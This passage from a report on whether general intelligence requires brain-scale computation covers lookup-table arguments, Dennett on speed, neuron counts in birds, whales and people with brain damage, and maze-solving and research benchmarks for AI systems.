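McDermott also argues that we should not be so sure that even the full table is unintelligent. He asks where it could come from. If actors had made up all the replies, the judge would in effect be talking to the actors after a delay, so he rules that out. Instead he supposes that researchers have written a program that accurately models a person's mind, and that everyone is willing to credit it with beliefs and intelligence. An automatic tool could then turn it into a table:

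1. The original program reads what the judge types, works out a reply, updates its stored beliefs and starts again.
2. The tool writes a separate branch of the program for each thing the judge could type.
3. Within a branch the input is already known, so the tool works out the reply and the new beliefs in advance and stores the reply as text.
4. It does the same for every possible second input, then every third, until the hour is used up.

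Programmers use similar methods to make ordinary software faster. McDermott counts about 10^367 possible inputs at each turn, so with 50 turns the result would have more than 10^17,500 branches. This is far larger than Block's estimate because it includes nonsense that a judge might type. The finished program would only compare the conversation so far with a list, and would no longer store beliefs or work anything out.

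The program's replies never change during this process, and McDermott sees no plausible point at which it would stop being intelligent. He concludes that we should grant the table whatever mental states we grant the original, and that the table is just a version of the same mind with a lifespan of one hour.

This is not very convincing. The lack of a sharp boundary does not show that nothing changes, just as a man can go bald without any single hair making the difference. Step 3 also has a more specific problem, because it requires the tool to run the original program on every possible conversation. If the original program thinks, then a great deal of thinking takes place while the tool builds the table. The finished table could be a recording of those thoughts, and McDermott refuses to count a recording of actors. He could reply that the tool is only a mindless set of rules, but so is any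 computer that runs a program, and he accepts that programs may have minds.

His more modest conclusion is that we can't dismiss the possibility that the table is intelligent, and that may be right. If so, it would count against the complexity requirement, because the table does almost no computation during a conversation. But it would be little use as a practical shortcut, since the table is too large to exist.

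This report defines general intelligence by performance, so a lookup table that did everything a person can would count as intelligent. This result, which some readers will find absurd, applies only to a machine that nobody can build. It has no bearing on the shortcuts that engineers might find.

### Thinking fast enough

Time, like memory, limits what a mind can do. Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, says that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that can't make sense of its surroundings in time to respond can't look after itself. He asks us to imagine one program running on two machines, one a million times slower than the other and built, say, from beer cans and string. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one could guide a body through the real world, so we might call only the fast one a mind. Slowing down the rest of the world would work as well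 as speeding up the machine, so Dennett does not think that anything mysterious happens above a certain speed.

This suggests that electronic computers might fail even with the right program, because they could be too slow. A flat, two-dimensional brain could in principle compute whatever ours does, but it would be too slow because signals would have to take turns where their paths crossed, like cars at traffic lights. A computer that does one thing at a time has a similar problem, so a machine mind would probably need a great many parts working at once.

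Suppose that each neuron is a tiny computer that uses its molecules to work out when to fire. A chip that had to imitate all this activity might fall behind the brain because its parts are larger than molecules, even though electronic signals travel much faster than nerve signals. If it did, no digital computer could control fast, intelligent behaviour as a brain does. Similarly, weather forecasters know the equations but cannot solve them accurately fast enough.

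Dennett called this supposition "not very likely, but hardly disproved". The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás told him that neurons have no way to exploit the speed of their molecules. A nerve impulse is a far larger event than a change in one molecule, and the molecule's effect would spread and amplify so slowly that all the time gained would be lost. Other neuroscientists were less certain, but none could suggest a faster mechanism. Dennett concluded that this line of argument was "inconclusive at best, and very likely forlorn". He still said he would bet that anything moving about the world with the quick wits of C-3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*, had an organic brain controlling it.

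His case was stronger in 1987 than it is now. Terrence Sejnowski had estimated that the brain performs 10^15 operations per second, about 100,000 times as many as the parallel computers of the day, and doubted that electronics would ever catch up. The supercomputer Frontier performs about 1,700 times as many operations per second as Sejnowski estimated for the brain. Anyone who still expects electronic computers to be too slow needs the argument about molecules, or some other reason to think that Sejnowski's estimate was much too low.

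Searle also thinks the biology of the brain matters, but for a different reason. Dennett thinks it might matter because nothing else may be fast enough to control intelligent behaviour. If a silicon brain did keep up, he would accept that it was a mind. Searle grants that silicon might reproduce everything a brain does, at full speed, but says this would give us no reason to think a mind was present. In his view, the brain's chemistry produces understanding, and a machine without the right causal powers could behave perfectly and still be a "total zombie". Dennett objects that no observation could then reveal who has a mind. For all anyone knew, the brains of left-handed people might lack the crucial power. He suspects that Searle's real subject is consciousness. If so, Searle's argument has no bearing on how much computation a machine needs to match what people can do.

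Dennett's argument supports only part of the complexity requirement. It gives a reason why a machine must finish its work in time, but not why that work must take a minimum amount of computation. Suppose a robot has half a second to catch a falling cup. On a computer that performs 10^15 FLOP/s, a program that needs 10^15 FLOP takes a second and misses. A program that needs only 10^12 FLOP takes a thousandth of a second, which leaves plenty of time to move the arm. Anyone who thinks that speed is essential to intelligence should therefore welcome shortcuts that reduce computation.

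### A ceiling and a floor

Shieber and Dennett set upper limits, on memory and time respectively, so a system can fail by needing too much of either but never by needing too little. Computer scientists have often thought of intelligence as working within such limits. Block quotes Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, who said that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search. In the 1990s, David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed requiring a machine to pass Turing's test with a program of reasonable size, which would show that it had compressed what it knew about the world. The complexity requirement instead sets a minimum, so a system can fail it by being too efficient.

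A limit on one resource can set a minimum for another. Book A takes up an impossible amount of space but needs only twenty steps, while Book B fits in a pocket but needs 600 lookups. A machine that cannot store every answer has to compute some of them. Stiefel and Coggan can use the arguments about tables to show, at most, that limited storage makes some computation necessary. They would still have to show by other means that the minimum is anywhere near the brain's own figure. The minimum for adding twenty large numbers is very low, and Aaronson thinks there is little hope of proving, with current mathematics, any large minimum for passing Turing's test.

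Definitions of intelligence treat resources in very different ways. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter ignored them in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their measure of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could generate. V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, so simple environments count for more. The formula does not include the agent's memory or computation. The agent's speed does not matter either, because the agent and the environment take turns, with no time limit on the agent's turn. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, gets the highest possible score.

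François Chollet, an AI researcher, objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is little evidence of intelligence, because a designer can give a system any amount of skill through enough built-in knowledge or training. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system gains new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had. A system scores well if it learns from only a few examples to handle situations quite unlike those it has met. Chollet mentioned that a measure could also reward systems for using less computation, time or energy, but he left these out of his formula.

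To compare these definitions with Stiefel and Coggan's, suppose systems A and B give identical answers to every question, equally quickly. They started with the same knowledge and learned from the same examples. The only difference is that A performs 10^15 FLOP/s and B performs 10^12.

| Definition | A and B | Block's table |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Equally intelligent | As intelligent as whoever it copies, while the stored replies last |
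| Chollet | Equally intelligent, or B more so if computation counts | Almost no intelligence, because its makers supplied every answer |
| Stiefel and Coggan | Only A can equal a human | Cannot equal a human |

Chollet's definition gives the most sensible results. By that definition, the table falls short because it can't cope with anything its makers did not foresee, and B loses nothing by using fewer resources. A measure like Chollet's would also test for the flexibility and adaptability that Stiefel and Coggan find lacking in clever code. B has as much of both as A, so their reason for distrusting shortcuts does not apply to it.

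If B ran the same program as A on a chip a thousand times slower, it would give the same answers too late. Dennett would deny that B was practically intelligent, and Stiefel and Coggan would agree, but Legg and Hutter's measure would still rate the two equally. In this case it makes sense to require more computation per second, because B's program needs it to answer in time.

When B is as fast as A, it is hard to see what A's extra computation contributes. Stiefel and Coggan could not count useless operations, since adding useless multiplications would bring B up to 10^15 FLOP/s without making it more intelligent. But B produces the same answers with a thousandth of A's operations, so they would need to explain why A's extra operations are not useless too.

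## Evidence from smaller, larger and damaged brains

Animals and people with very different amounts of brain tissue sometimes do the same things, which allows something close to the comparison between A and B. If general intelligence needs brain-scale computation, ability should fall as the amount of neural computation falls. Nobody can measure an animal's operations per second, so researchers mostly count neurons as a rough substitute.

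### Crows, parrots and bees

Crows and parrots seem at first to be good evidence that general intelligence doesn't require as much computation as a human brain. New Caledonian crows use a short stick to fetch a longer one that they need to reach food, and ravens choose a tool and keep it to open a box hours later. *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species* (Ströckens, Neves and colleagues, 2022) credits the crow family with skills that match those of monkeys and apes. Yet the brain of a macaw, a large parrot, is about the size of a walnut, while a macaque monkey's is closer to the size of a lemon.

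But a small brain can contain a lot of neurons. Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues counted the neurons of 28 bird species in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016). They ground brain tissue into an even suspension, stained the cell nuclei and counted them in small samples. Parrots and songbirds had on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same weight. Parrots and the crow family also had an unusually large share of their neurons in the pallium, the bird counterpart of the cerebral cortex. The macaw has more neurons there than the macaque, according to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’* (2016).

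This result supports the requirement, because clever birds seem to have about as many neurons as monkeys of similar intelligence, packed more tightly. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* also reports that bird species with more neurons in the pallium invent new behaviours more often. But Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a senior author of the 2016 study, acknowledged that the link between neuron count and intelligence was not yet firmly established.

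Some neurons may also do more computation than others. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* points out that birds lack pyramidal neurons, the cells with long fibres that are common in the mammalian cortex, and argues that birds would need more neurons than mammals to do the same computations. If so, a crow performs tasks comparable to a monkey's with less computation than its neuron count suggests.

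Ströckens and colleagues tested the link between neuron number and intelligence on the ostrich, which has the largest brain of any bird but isn't known for being clever. They examined one brain hemisphere from each of four ostriches, four pigeons, four chickens and twelve crows and rooks. The crows and rooks had over 300 million pallial neurons per hemisphere, the ostriches about 200 million, and the pigeons and chickens fewer than 100 million. With so few birds, only the rooks' lead over the ostriches was statistically clear. The crow family differed more in two areas that combine information from elsewhere in the brain, where it had twice as many neurons as the other birds. So the location of neurons seems to matter as well as their number.

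A crow's pallium has about a twenty-fifth as many neurons as a human cortex, and crows cannot do most of what people do. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* warns against using findings about clever birds to argue that humans and other animals do not differ in ability.

Insects have far fewer neurons still. A honeybee has about a million, or one for every 86,000 in a human brain. In 2001, Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained honeybees to look at a colour and then fly to whichever of two targets matched it. The bees then matched patterns they had never seen in training, and other bees learned to choose the target that did not match. They had apparently learned a rule about sameness or difference, not just a particular colour. A fruit fly has fewer than 200,000 neurons but can perform aerobatics, follow smells, court and fight.

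These experiments show that a seemingly advanced ability may need very little computation. They are much weaker evidence about general intelligence, since a bee that can match patterns still can't learn most of the other things a person can.

### Elephants and whales

Some animals have more neurons than people do. In 2014, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted 257 billion in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human total. About 98 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, and only 5.6 billion were in the cortex. This could explain why elephants are not cleverer than people, if intelligence depends on the number of neurons in the cortex rather than in the whole brain.

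That explanation does not work for the long-finned pilot whale. Another team estimated in 2014 that its cortex has 37 billion neurons. They used a different counting method, which tends to give about 20 billion for the human cortex instead of 16 billion, so the whale probably has about twice as many cortical neurons as a person.

| Animal | Neurons in the cortex or pallium | Compared with a person |
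|---|---|---|
| Long-finned pilot whale | 37 billion | about 2 times |
| Human | 16 billion | 1 |
| African elephant | 5.6 billion | about a third |
| Crows and rooks | over 600 million | about 1/25 |
| Ostrich | about 400 million | about 1/40 |
| Pigeon and chicken | under 200 million | under 1/80 |

Nothing suggests that pilot whales have the full range of human abilities, though they may be more intelligent than we know, since they are hard to test without hands and at sea. This counts against any simple rule that more neurons bring more intelligence. It does not contradict the requirement, which is only a necessary condition.

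### People born without a cerebellum

The human cerebellum has over 50 billion neurons, more than half of the brain's total. A few people are born with almost none of it. *Small but Mighty* (Fiez and Stoodley, 2024) reports that in all well-studied cases the person had problems with movement, such as late walking and slurred speech, and with cognition, such as delayed language, low intelligence or poor results at school. It calls the popular story that some of these people live entirely normal lives a "neuromyth".

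*Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria* (Costanzo, Zanni and colleagues, 2022) shows that published cases of cerebellar agenesis vary widely in severity. One of the mildest cases was a 22-year-old man with poor coordination but otherwise typical neuropsychological development, while two of the most severely affected were children who had trouble with reasoning, speech and social cues and performed obsessive rituals. Costanzo and colleagues followed a girl from age 5 to 15. At first she had a mild intellectual impairment, an unsteady walk, and difficulties with language and memory. Her verbal memory had declined by age 11, and at 15 she was too uncooperative to complete the tests. She also had a malformed cortex and two rare gene variants, so the missing cerebellum may not have caused the decline.

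Many people with this condition die early, so researchers see only some of them, and the survivors usually still have small pieces of cerebellum. Tests may also miss some of the harm. Fiez and Stoodley note that people with a damaged cerebellum can score within the normal range and still be unable to perform at their best or learn new things easily.

Even after allowing for all this, some people can talk, read and reason with less than half the usual number of neurons, though their brains may still do more than half the usual computation. Most neurons in the cerebellum are granule cells, which receive only about four inputs each, whereas a large neuron in the cortex receives thousands. Someone without a cerebellum is therefore missing a much smaller share of the usual synapses than of the usual neurons.

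### People with one hemisphere

Losing a hemisphere is a better test because it removes about half of the cortex, with its usual mix of cells and connections. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy. *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults* (Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) studied six adults aged 20 to 31 who had this operation between the ages of three months and 11 years. Four had lost the right hemisphere and two the left.

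Kliemann and colleagues report the patients' scores on two parts of a standard intelligence test, on which the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. The patients scored between 91 and 118 on verbal comprehension, with a mean of about 105. They did worse on perceptual tasks, such as copying a pattern with blocks, scoring between 72 and 95, with a mean of 85. The operation also commonly leaves people weak on one side of the body and blind in half of the visual field, though they may partly recover.

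*Reorganization of the Social Brain* (Kliemann and colleagues, 2021) examined social abilities in four such adults, some of whom may also have taken part in the earlier study. The three who had lost the right hemisphere had a mean IQ of 94, against 99 for the healthy comparison group. All four had finished high school. They behaved normally with the researchers, but all described some difficulties in everyday social life, such as having few friends or having trouble reading non-verbal signals.

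Kliemann and colleagues chose high-functioning adults for the 2019 study, so the participants' scores show what is possible with one hemisphere, not what usually happens.

The remaining hemisphere may also have reorganised. Kliemann and colleagues measured how activity in 200 of its regions rose and fell together while the person rested in a scanner. Regions within the same network were about as closely linked as in 1,482 healthy people, but the links between different networks were much stronger. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, saw a similar increase in a high-functioning man six years after surgeons disconnected one of his hemispheres following a stroke in adulthood. The stronger links might mean that the remaining half does more computation than it would in an intact brain, though nobody has measured whether it does. If it does, total computation fell by less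 than half.

### Ten bits per second

People's actions also convey surprisingly little information for the amount of brain behind them. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second. Their measure is

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

H(A) is the uncertainty, in bits, about what a person will do in the next second. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows C, which is the task and everything that has happened so far. For a typist who copies a manuscript without mistakes, H(A|C) is zero. A fast typist produces two words a second, or about ten letters. English letters are so predictable that each carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

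Other activities give similar results. A champion who memorised a scrambled Rubik's cube in 5.5 seconds took in about 12 bits per second, and the record for memorising binary digits is equivalent to 5 bits per second. The rates for reading and recognising objects are higher, at roughly 30 to 50. The six million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, so the senses take in around 100 million times as much information as behaviour uses.

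Zheng and Meister cannot explain why this takes so many neurons. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons reproduces much of how macaques make simple decisions, while the human prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and decisions, has about a billion. They reject the usual explanation, that neurons are so unreliable the brain has to average over many of them, because a single neuron in a monkey's cortex can tell two images apart as precisely as the whole monkey can. If they are right, this weakens one of Carlsmith's reasons for thinking a computer could match the brain with fewer operations.

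One possible explanation for the extra neurons is that they let the brain switch quickly between tasks. A driver, for example, looks from the road to the mirror to the speedometer and needs different information from each. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister says it would be interesting to model this switching and see how large a circuit it needs.

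Some scientists think the figure of 10 bits per second leaves too much out. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that it omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would make the rate vastly higher. He found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the question, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second. The calculation assumes 14 groups of joints with ten possible positions each, recorded ten times a second. This is probably too high as a measure of behaviour, because joints move together and in predictable ways. Even if it were right, the senses would take in millions of times more information.

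The rate may also depend on the task. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, found that people following a moving target used new information at a higher rate when the task was harder. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, estimated an even lower rate of 3 to 4 bits per second for the mental control that selects what to attend to.

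None of these figures measures computation. Factoring RSA-240, for example, involves few bits but a great deal of computation. The low rate makes it reasonable to ask why the brain has so many neurons, but it does not show that a machine could produce the same behaviour with fewer operations.

### Half a brain or a tenth

The people with one hemisphere make it hard to believe that anything with less computation than a normal human brain must fall short of human intelligence, as a strict reading of the complexity requirement implies. A defender of the strict reading could point to their lower perceptual scores, or argue that the remaining hemisphere works harder. But these people can learn, converse and reason about unfamiliar things, and a standard of general intelligence that excluded them would also exclude many people with intact brains.

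However, Stiefel and Coggan claim only that general intelligence requires the same order of magnitude of computation as a human brain, and half a brain is well within a factor of ten. Testing this claim would require someone with ordinary abilities and at most a tenth of the usual brain. The closest candidates are rare people with hydrocephalus, in which fluid builds up inside the skull. In 2007, French doctors described a 44-year-old civil servant whose brain had become a thin layer around a large pool of fluid. He had an IQ of 75. But the fluid may have compressed his brain tissue more than destroyed it, and nobody counted his neurons.

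No animal species with a tenth of our cortical neurons comes close to the full range of human abilities. This fits the order-of-magnitude version, but it is fairly weak support. People also differ from crows in having language, hands, schools and a long childhood, so the number of neurons may not be what holds crows back. All these brains are also made of neurons, so comparing them cannot show whether a well-designed program would need far fewer operations.

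## What solving mazes shows

Programs already navigate mazes with far fewer operations than a brain performs. Stiefel and Coggan don't accept this as a counterexample to the complexity requirement, and they present their refusal as a consequence of their claim about computation. The refusal is reasonable, but because people do so many other things. A supercomputer that could only solve mazes would be no nearer to human intelligence than a toy that could only do the same. This reason doesn't depend on their claim about computation, so excluding mazes doesn't support the requirement.

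Stiefel and Coggan also say that even building a footpath, which involves spatial planning and several tools, takes more computational performance than any AI system of 2023 could achieve, though they give no figure. Still, the example shows that a printed maze leaves out much of the work of dealing with a real place.

### A maze with a map

Breadth-first search is a standard way to find the shortest route through a maze when the solver can see the whole layout. Write 0 on the starting square, 1 on every open square next to it, 2 on every unnumbered open square next to a 1, and so on until the goal has a number. In this small grid, the solver can move up, down, left or right:

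| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 (start) | 1 | wall | 5 |
| Row 2 | wall | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Row 3 | 4 | 3 | wall | 5 |
| Row 4 | 5 | wall | no number | 6 (goal) |

The goal gets a 6, so the shortest route takes six moves. Moving repeatedly from the goal to a neighbouring square whose number is one lower traces this route in reverse. The search involved checking four directions from at most ten squares, or at most 40 checks. A 30-by-30 maze needs at most 3,600 checks.

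This method stores a number for each square, but a program needs much less memory if its route can include detours. In a maze without loops, a walker who keeps one hand on the wall always reaches the exit and goes along each passage at most twice. Apart from the map, a program that does this in a 30-by-30 maze has to store only its position, which takes 10 bits, and its direction, which takes 2. In 2005 the computer scientist Omer Reingold proved that a program can also find a way through mazes with loops, using memory that grows only as the logarithm of the maze's size.

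### A mechanical mouse and a slime mould

Around 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a mechanical mouse that found its way through a maze of 25 squares with movable partitions. A motor under the floor moved the mouse with a magnet, and telephone relays, a kind of electrical switch, controlled the motor. On its first run the mouse searched by trial and error while the relays recorded the direction in which it last left each square. On the next run it followed those directions straight to the goal. If someone moved a partition, the mouse bumped into it, searched again and replaced the old directions.

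The mouse stored one of four directions for each of the maze's 25 squares, which took two bits per square and 50 bits in all. It could learn and change its plans, which resembles the adaptation that Stiefel and Coggan demand, but adapting takes very little computation in a world that small where only the position of a wall ever changes.

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single large cell with many nuclei and no neurons. It pumps fluid through a network of tubes. In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let one fill a maze and put food at two points, and it withdrew from everything except the shortest route between them. *Current-reinforced random walks for constructing transport networks* describes a similar experiment with a more complicated maze, in which the tubes on longer routes gradually died out, leaving only the shortest route after 12 hours. Roughly, more fluid flows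 along shorter routes, and tubes that carry more fluid grow thicker.

Like breadth-first search, the mould tries every corridor at once, but with its body. *Stepwise slime mould growth as a template for urban design* calls this "adaptive physical computing", and nobody knows how to convert it into FLOP/s. This process is also far too slow for the quick responses that Dennett thinks a mind needs. Nor do these experiments show that the mould learns mazes, since researchers never give the same mould the same maze twice, according to the review *Thoughts from the forest floor*.

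### Small networks and large ones

Neural networks allow a more useful comparison because they also perform the broad range of tasks at issue. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, introduced a network that improves its answer by running the same two modules repeatedly. They trained it on 1,000 mazes of 30 by 30 squares, each with a shortest route of more than 110 steps, and counted an answer as correct only if it gave a shortest route. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced the two modules with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model.

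| System | Parameters | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 85.3% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 74.5% |
| Tiny Recursive Model without attention layers | 19 million | 0% |
| Ordinary network that answers directly | 27 million | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1, a language model | 671 billion | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 and o3-mini-high, language models | undisclosed | 0% |

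DeepSeek R1 has nearly 100,000 times as many parameters as the Tiny Recursive Model, yet it solved none of the mazes. The comparison favours the small networks because they had been trained on a thousand mazes of exactly this kind. They are also specialised, so Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, had to use separately trained versions of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model for mazes and for Sudoku. They found that the maze version forms most of its route in the first round of computation, because it receives the whole maze at the start.

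Later networks are simpler or much smaller. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, matched the Tiny Recursive Model on these mazes with a simpler design that uses as many parameters and as much computation. Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Recursive Message Passing*, solved more than 99 per cent of 30-by-30 mazes with a network of 32,000 parameters, though their mazes had only one correct route. They built the maze's layout into the network, so each open square exchanged information only with its open neighbours. Giving this layout to a different network of the same size raised its score from 18.6 to 99.4 per cent. A designer who knows the structure of a task can evidently make a very small network for it, but nobody knows how to describe the structure of everything people do.

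A network with few parameters can still do a lot of computation. With the settings that Jolicoeur-Martineau reports, the Tiny Recursive Model applies its network 336 times to a grid of 900 squares. That comes to a few trillion FLOP per maze, roughly a billion times the number of checks in breadth-first search. When both find the shortest route, they produce the same output with very different amounts of computation, as with sorting.

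Language models have since become good at simple mazes. In *Lost in the Grid* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash solved about 98 per cent of the mazes in a single answer, and all of them when it could make up to three moves at a time and see the result. GPT-6.1 solved 82 to 89 per cent in a single answer and at least 96 per cent when it could also move in stages.

AI models solve mazes very inefficiently. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave models pictures of mazes and found that they typically write the picture out as a grid of text and then try one route after another in words. GPT-5.5 solved 96 of 100 mazes this way. It used about 2,200 tokens, the fragments of text that such models read and write, for each maze it solved, and each token it writes takes a pass through a very large network. On 20-by-20 mazes it solved four out of ten, and in three of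 those four the right answer was that no route existed. The low score was partly due to a limit of 8,192 tokens, which cut it off twice. Rodríguez Salgado says that people trace such mazes in seconds, but he did not time anyone.

Reading a maze from a picture can be harder for an AI model than solving it. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31 of the 100 mazes when it received them as pictures and 90 when it received the same mazes as text.

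### Places nobody has mapped

Animals rarely see their surroundings from above, so they have to work out what is in front of them, remember where they have been and change their route when something blocks it. A desert ant can wander more than a hundred metres from its nest for food and then walk almost straight home, because it keeps track of the directions and distances it has travelled. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik taught rats three routes to food and then blocked the shortest at a point it shared with the second shortest. Most of the rats turned back and took the third route without trying the second, though later versions of the experiment gave mixed results.

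Some language models do badly when they have to explore. In *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026), a model learns about the maze only from short text replies to its moves. Several lightweight models did no better than random moves once the maze measured five by four squares, though stronger models might do better.

In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments*, Guruprasad, Rivera and colleagues (2026) showed models the whole maze but did not explain its keys, doors, switches and gates. Claude Opus 4.8 and two other models solved 6 mazes in 150 attempts. They had some success with keys, which match their doors in colour. They failed in all 105 attempts that involved a switch and a gate, even though in 38 of these the model stood on a working switch and only had to use it.

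These scores probably understate what the models can do, because Guruprasad and colleagues deliberately chose a hard format in which the models saw only pictures. In their preliminary tests, removing the text description of the maze cut successes from 27 to 5 out of 45.

Animal navigation suggests that finding a way through the real world, like solving a printed maze, does not need computation on the scale of a human brain. A desert ant has fewer than a million neurons and a rat about 200 million, far fewer than a person. So the mazes that language models fail to solve do not necessarily take much computation, and the models may just lack the right methods. Ants and rats are more specialized than people, so their success doesn't show how much computation a general intelligence needs.

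### From one cheap task to many

The inference from mazes to general intelligence is easier to check in symbols. Let C(T) be the least computation per second with which any possible system could do every task in a set T as well and as fast as a person. If M contains only mazes and G contains everything people can do, then

C(M) ≤ C(G)

because anything that can do all of G can also solve mazes. A cheap maze solver shows that C(M) is small. This is compatible with any larger value of C(G), whether that is 10^9 FLOP/s or 10^15, so it neither proves nor refutes the complexity requirement.

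A narrow task that needs a lot of computation would be much more informative. No one has proved that a single human skill needs 10^15 FLOP/s, but such a proof would show that general intelligence needs at least as much, and would establish the minimum Stiefel and Coggan argue for.

Opponents of the requirement might answer that G is only a long list of narrow tasks. If each takes as little computation as solving a maze, a machine could store an equally light solution to every one. Suppose, for illustration, that there are a million tasks and each needs 10^10 FLOP/s. Doing them all at once would take 10^16 FLOP/s, about what Sharma estimates a brain uses. But a person does only a few at a time, and a machine that did one at a time would need 10^10 FLOP/s plus the computation needed to choose which one to do.

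Choosing from a fixed list can take little computation. If the machine describes its situation with 1,000 numbers and compares these with a stored description of each skill, one choice takes about 2 × 10^9 FLOP. Ten choices a second would take 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. The total would be tens of thousands of times less than 10^15 FLOP/s. However, the machine would need enough memory for every skill.

The weakness of this scheme is that it assumes the list is complete. General intelligence includes unfamiliar tasks, which people often handle by combining skills in new ways. A million skills can form 10^30 different sequences of five, so the machine could not store a solution for each sequence. It would have to work out a good combination for each unfamiliar task or learn a new skill, and either might take far more computation than picking a skill from the list.

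Jiang, Luo and Meng (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, tested three older language models, including GPT-4o, on mazes of up to 30 by 30 squares. Once the mazes reached 10 by 10, the models almost never found a complete route. On much larger mazes, they still correctly answered 30 to 75 per cent of questions that tested separate skills, such as which squares were open or which way the goal lay. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models have difficulty combining these skills. Accumulated error may explain some of this difficulty, since a solver that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes only about 8 per cent of 50-step routes. When a simple program moved along the corridors and GPT-4o chose only at junctions, the success rate rose by as much as 92 percentage points on medium-sized mazes, but the improvement did not last in 30 by 30 mazes.

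Skills can also share parts, so a general system would need less computation than a list of separate solutions. Zhang and colleagues trained only the vision module of a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, to read the boards of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The model's success rate on mazes, which were not part of this training, rose from 13.8 to 67.1 per cent.

There is less evidence about how a machine would choose the right method. *Library of Layers (LoL)* (2026) describes a network with a router, a component that decides which layers to use and in what order. After training on 7.2 million mazes, the network could carry out several search strategies, including breadth-first search. But the router received a description of the strategy to use, so it never had to work out which one suited the maze. A general intelligence would have to choose its own strategy in unfamiliar situations,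 and nobody has measured how much computation that takes.

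## What producing text shows

Stiefel and Coggan count producing written text as a limited domain, like solving mazes. This was a reasonable view of chatbots in 2023, but solving a maze is a single task, while many different tasks involve producing text. Recipes, computer programs and mathematical proofs are all text, and someone who can write one of them may be very bad at writing the other two. How much a text-producing system shows about general intelligence therefore depends on what it can write.

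### Proofs and experiments

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude, the company's language model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and that two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified it the day after its release. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

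Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and chose the approach, which combined two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting. In his announcement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He does not yet understand all of the argument.

Finding a proof that mathematicians had sought for more than 160 years surely took cognitive ability of the highest kind. The proof is weaker evidence of agency, which Stiefel and Coggan require along with adaptation, because a person chose the goal and the direction.

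Experimental research is a better test of adaptation, because each result should change what the researcher does next. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set eight problems in AI research for 20 models and 24 human experts, with at least two experts on each problem. The models and experts only described experiments in words, and a separate AI system wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. Each attempt could use one H100, a processor common in AI research, for up to 40 hours. A model that took 20 hours to reach the score that the best expert reached in 40 would get a rating of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average and the experts' cost $9,123, mostly because of salaries.

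The experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest of them first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model classify 540 of the models' submissions by originality. None contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions.

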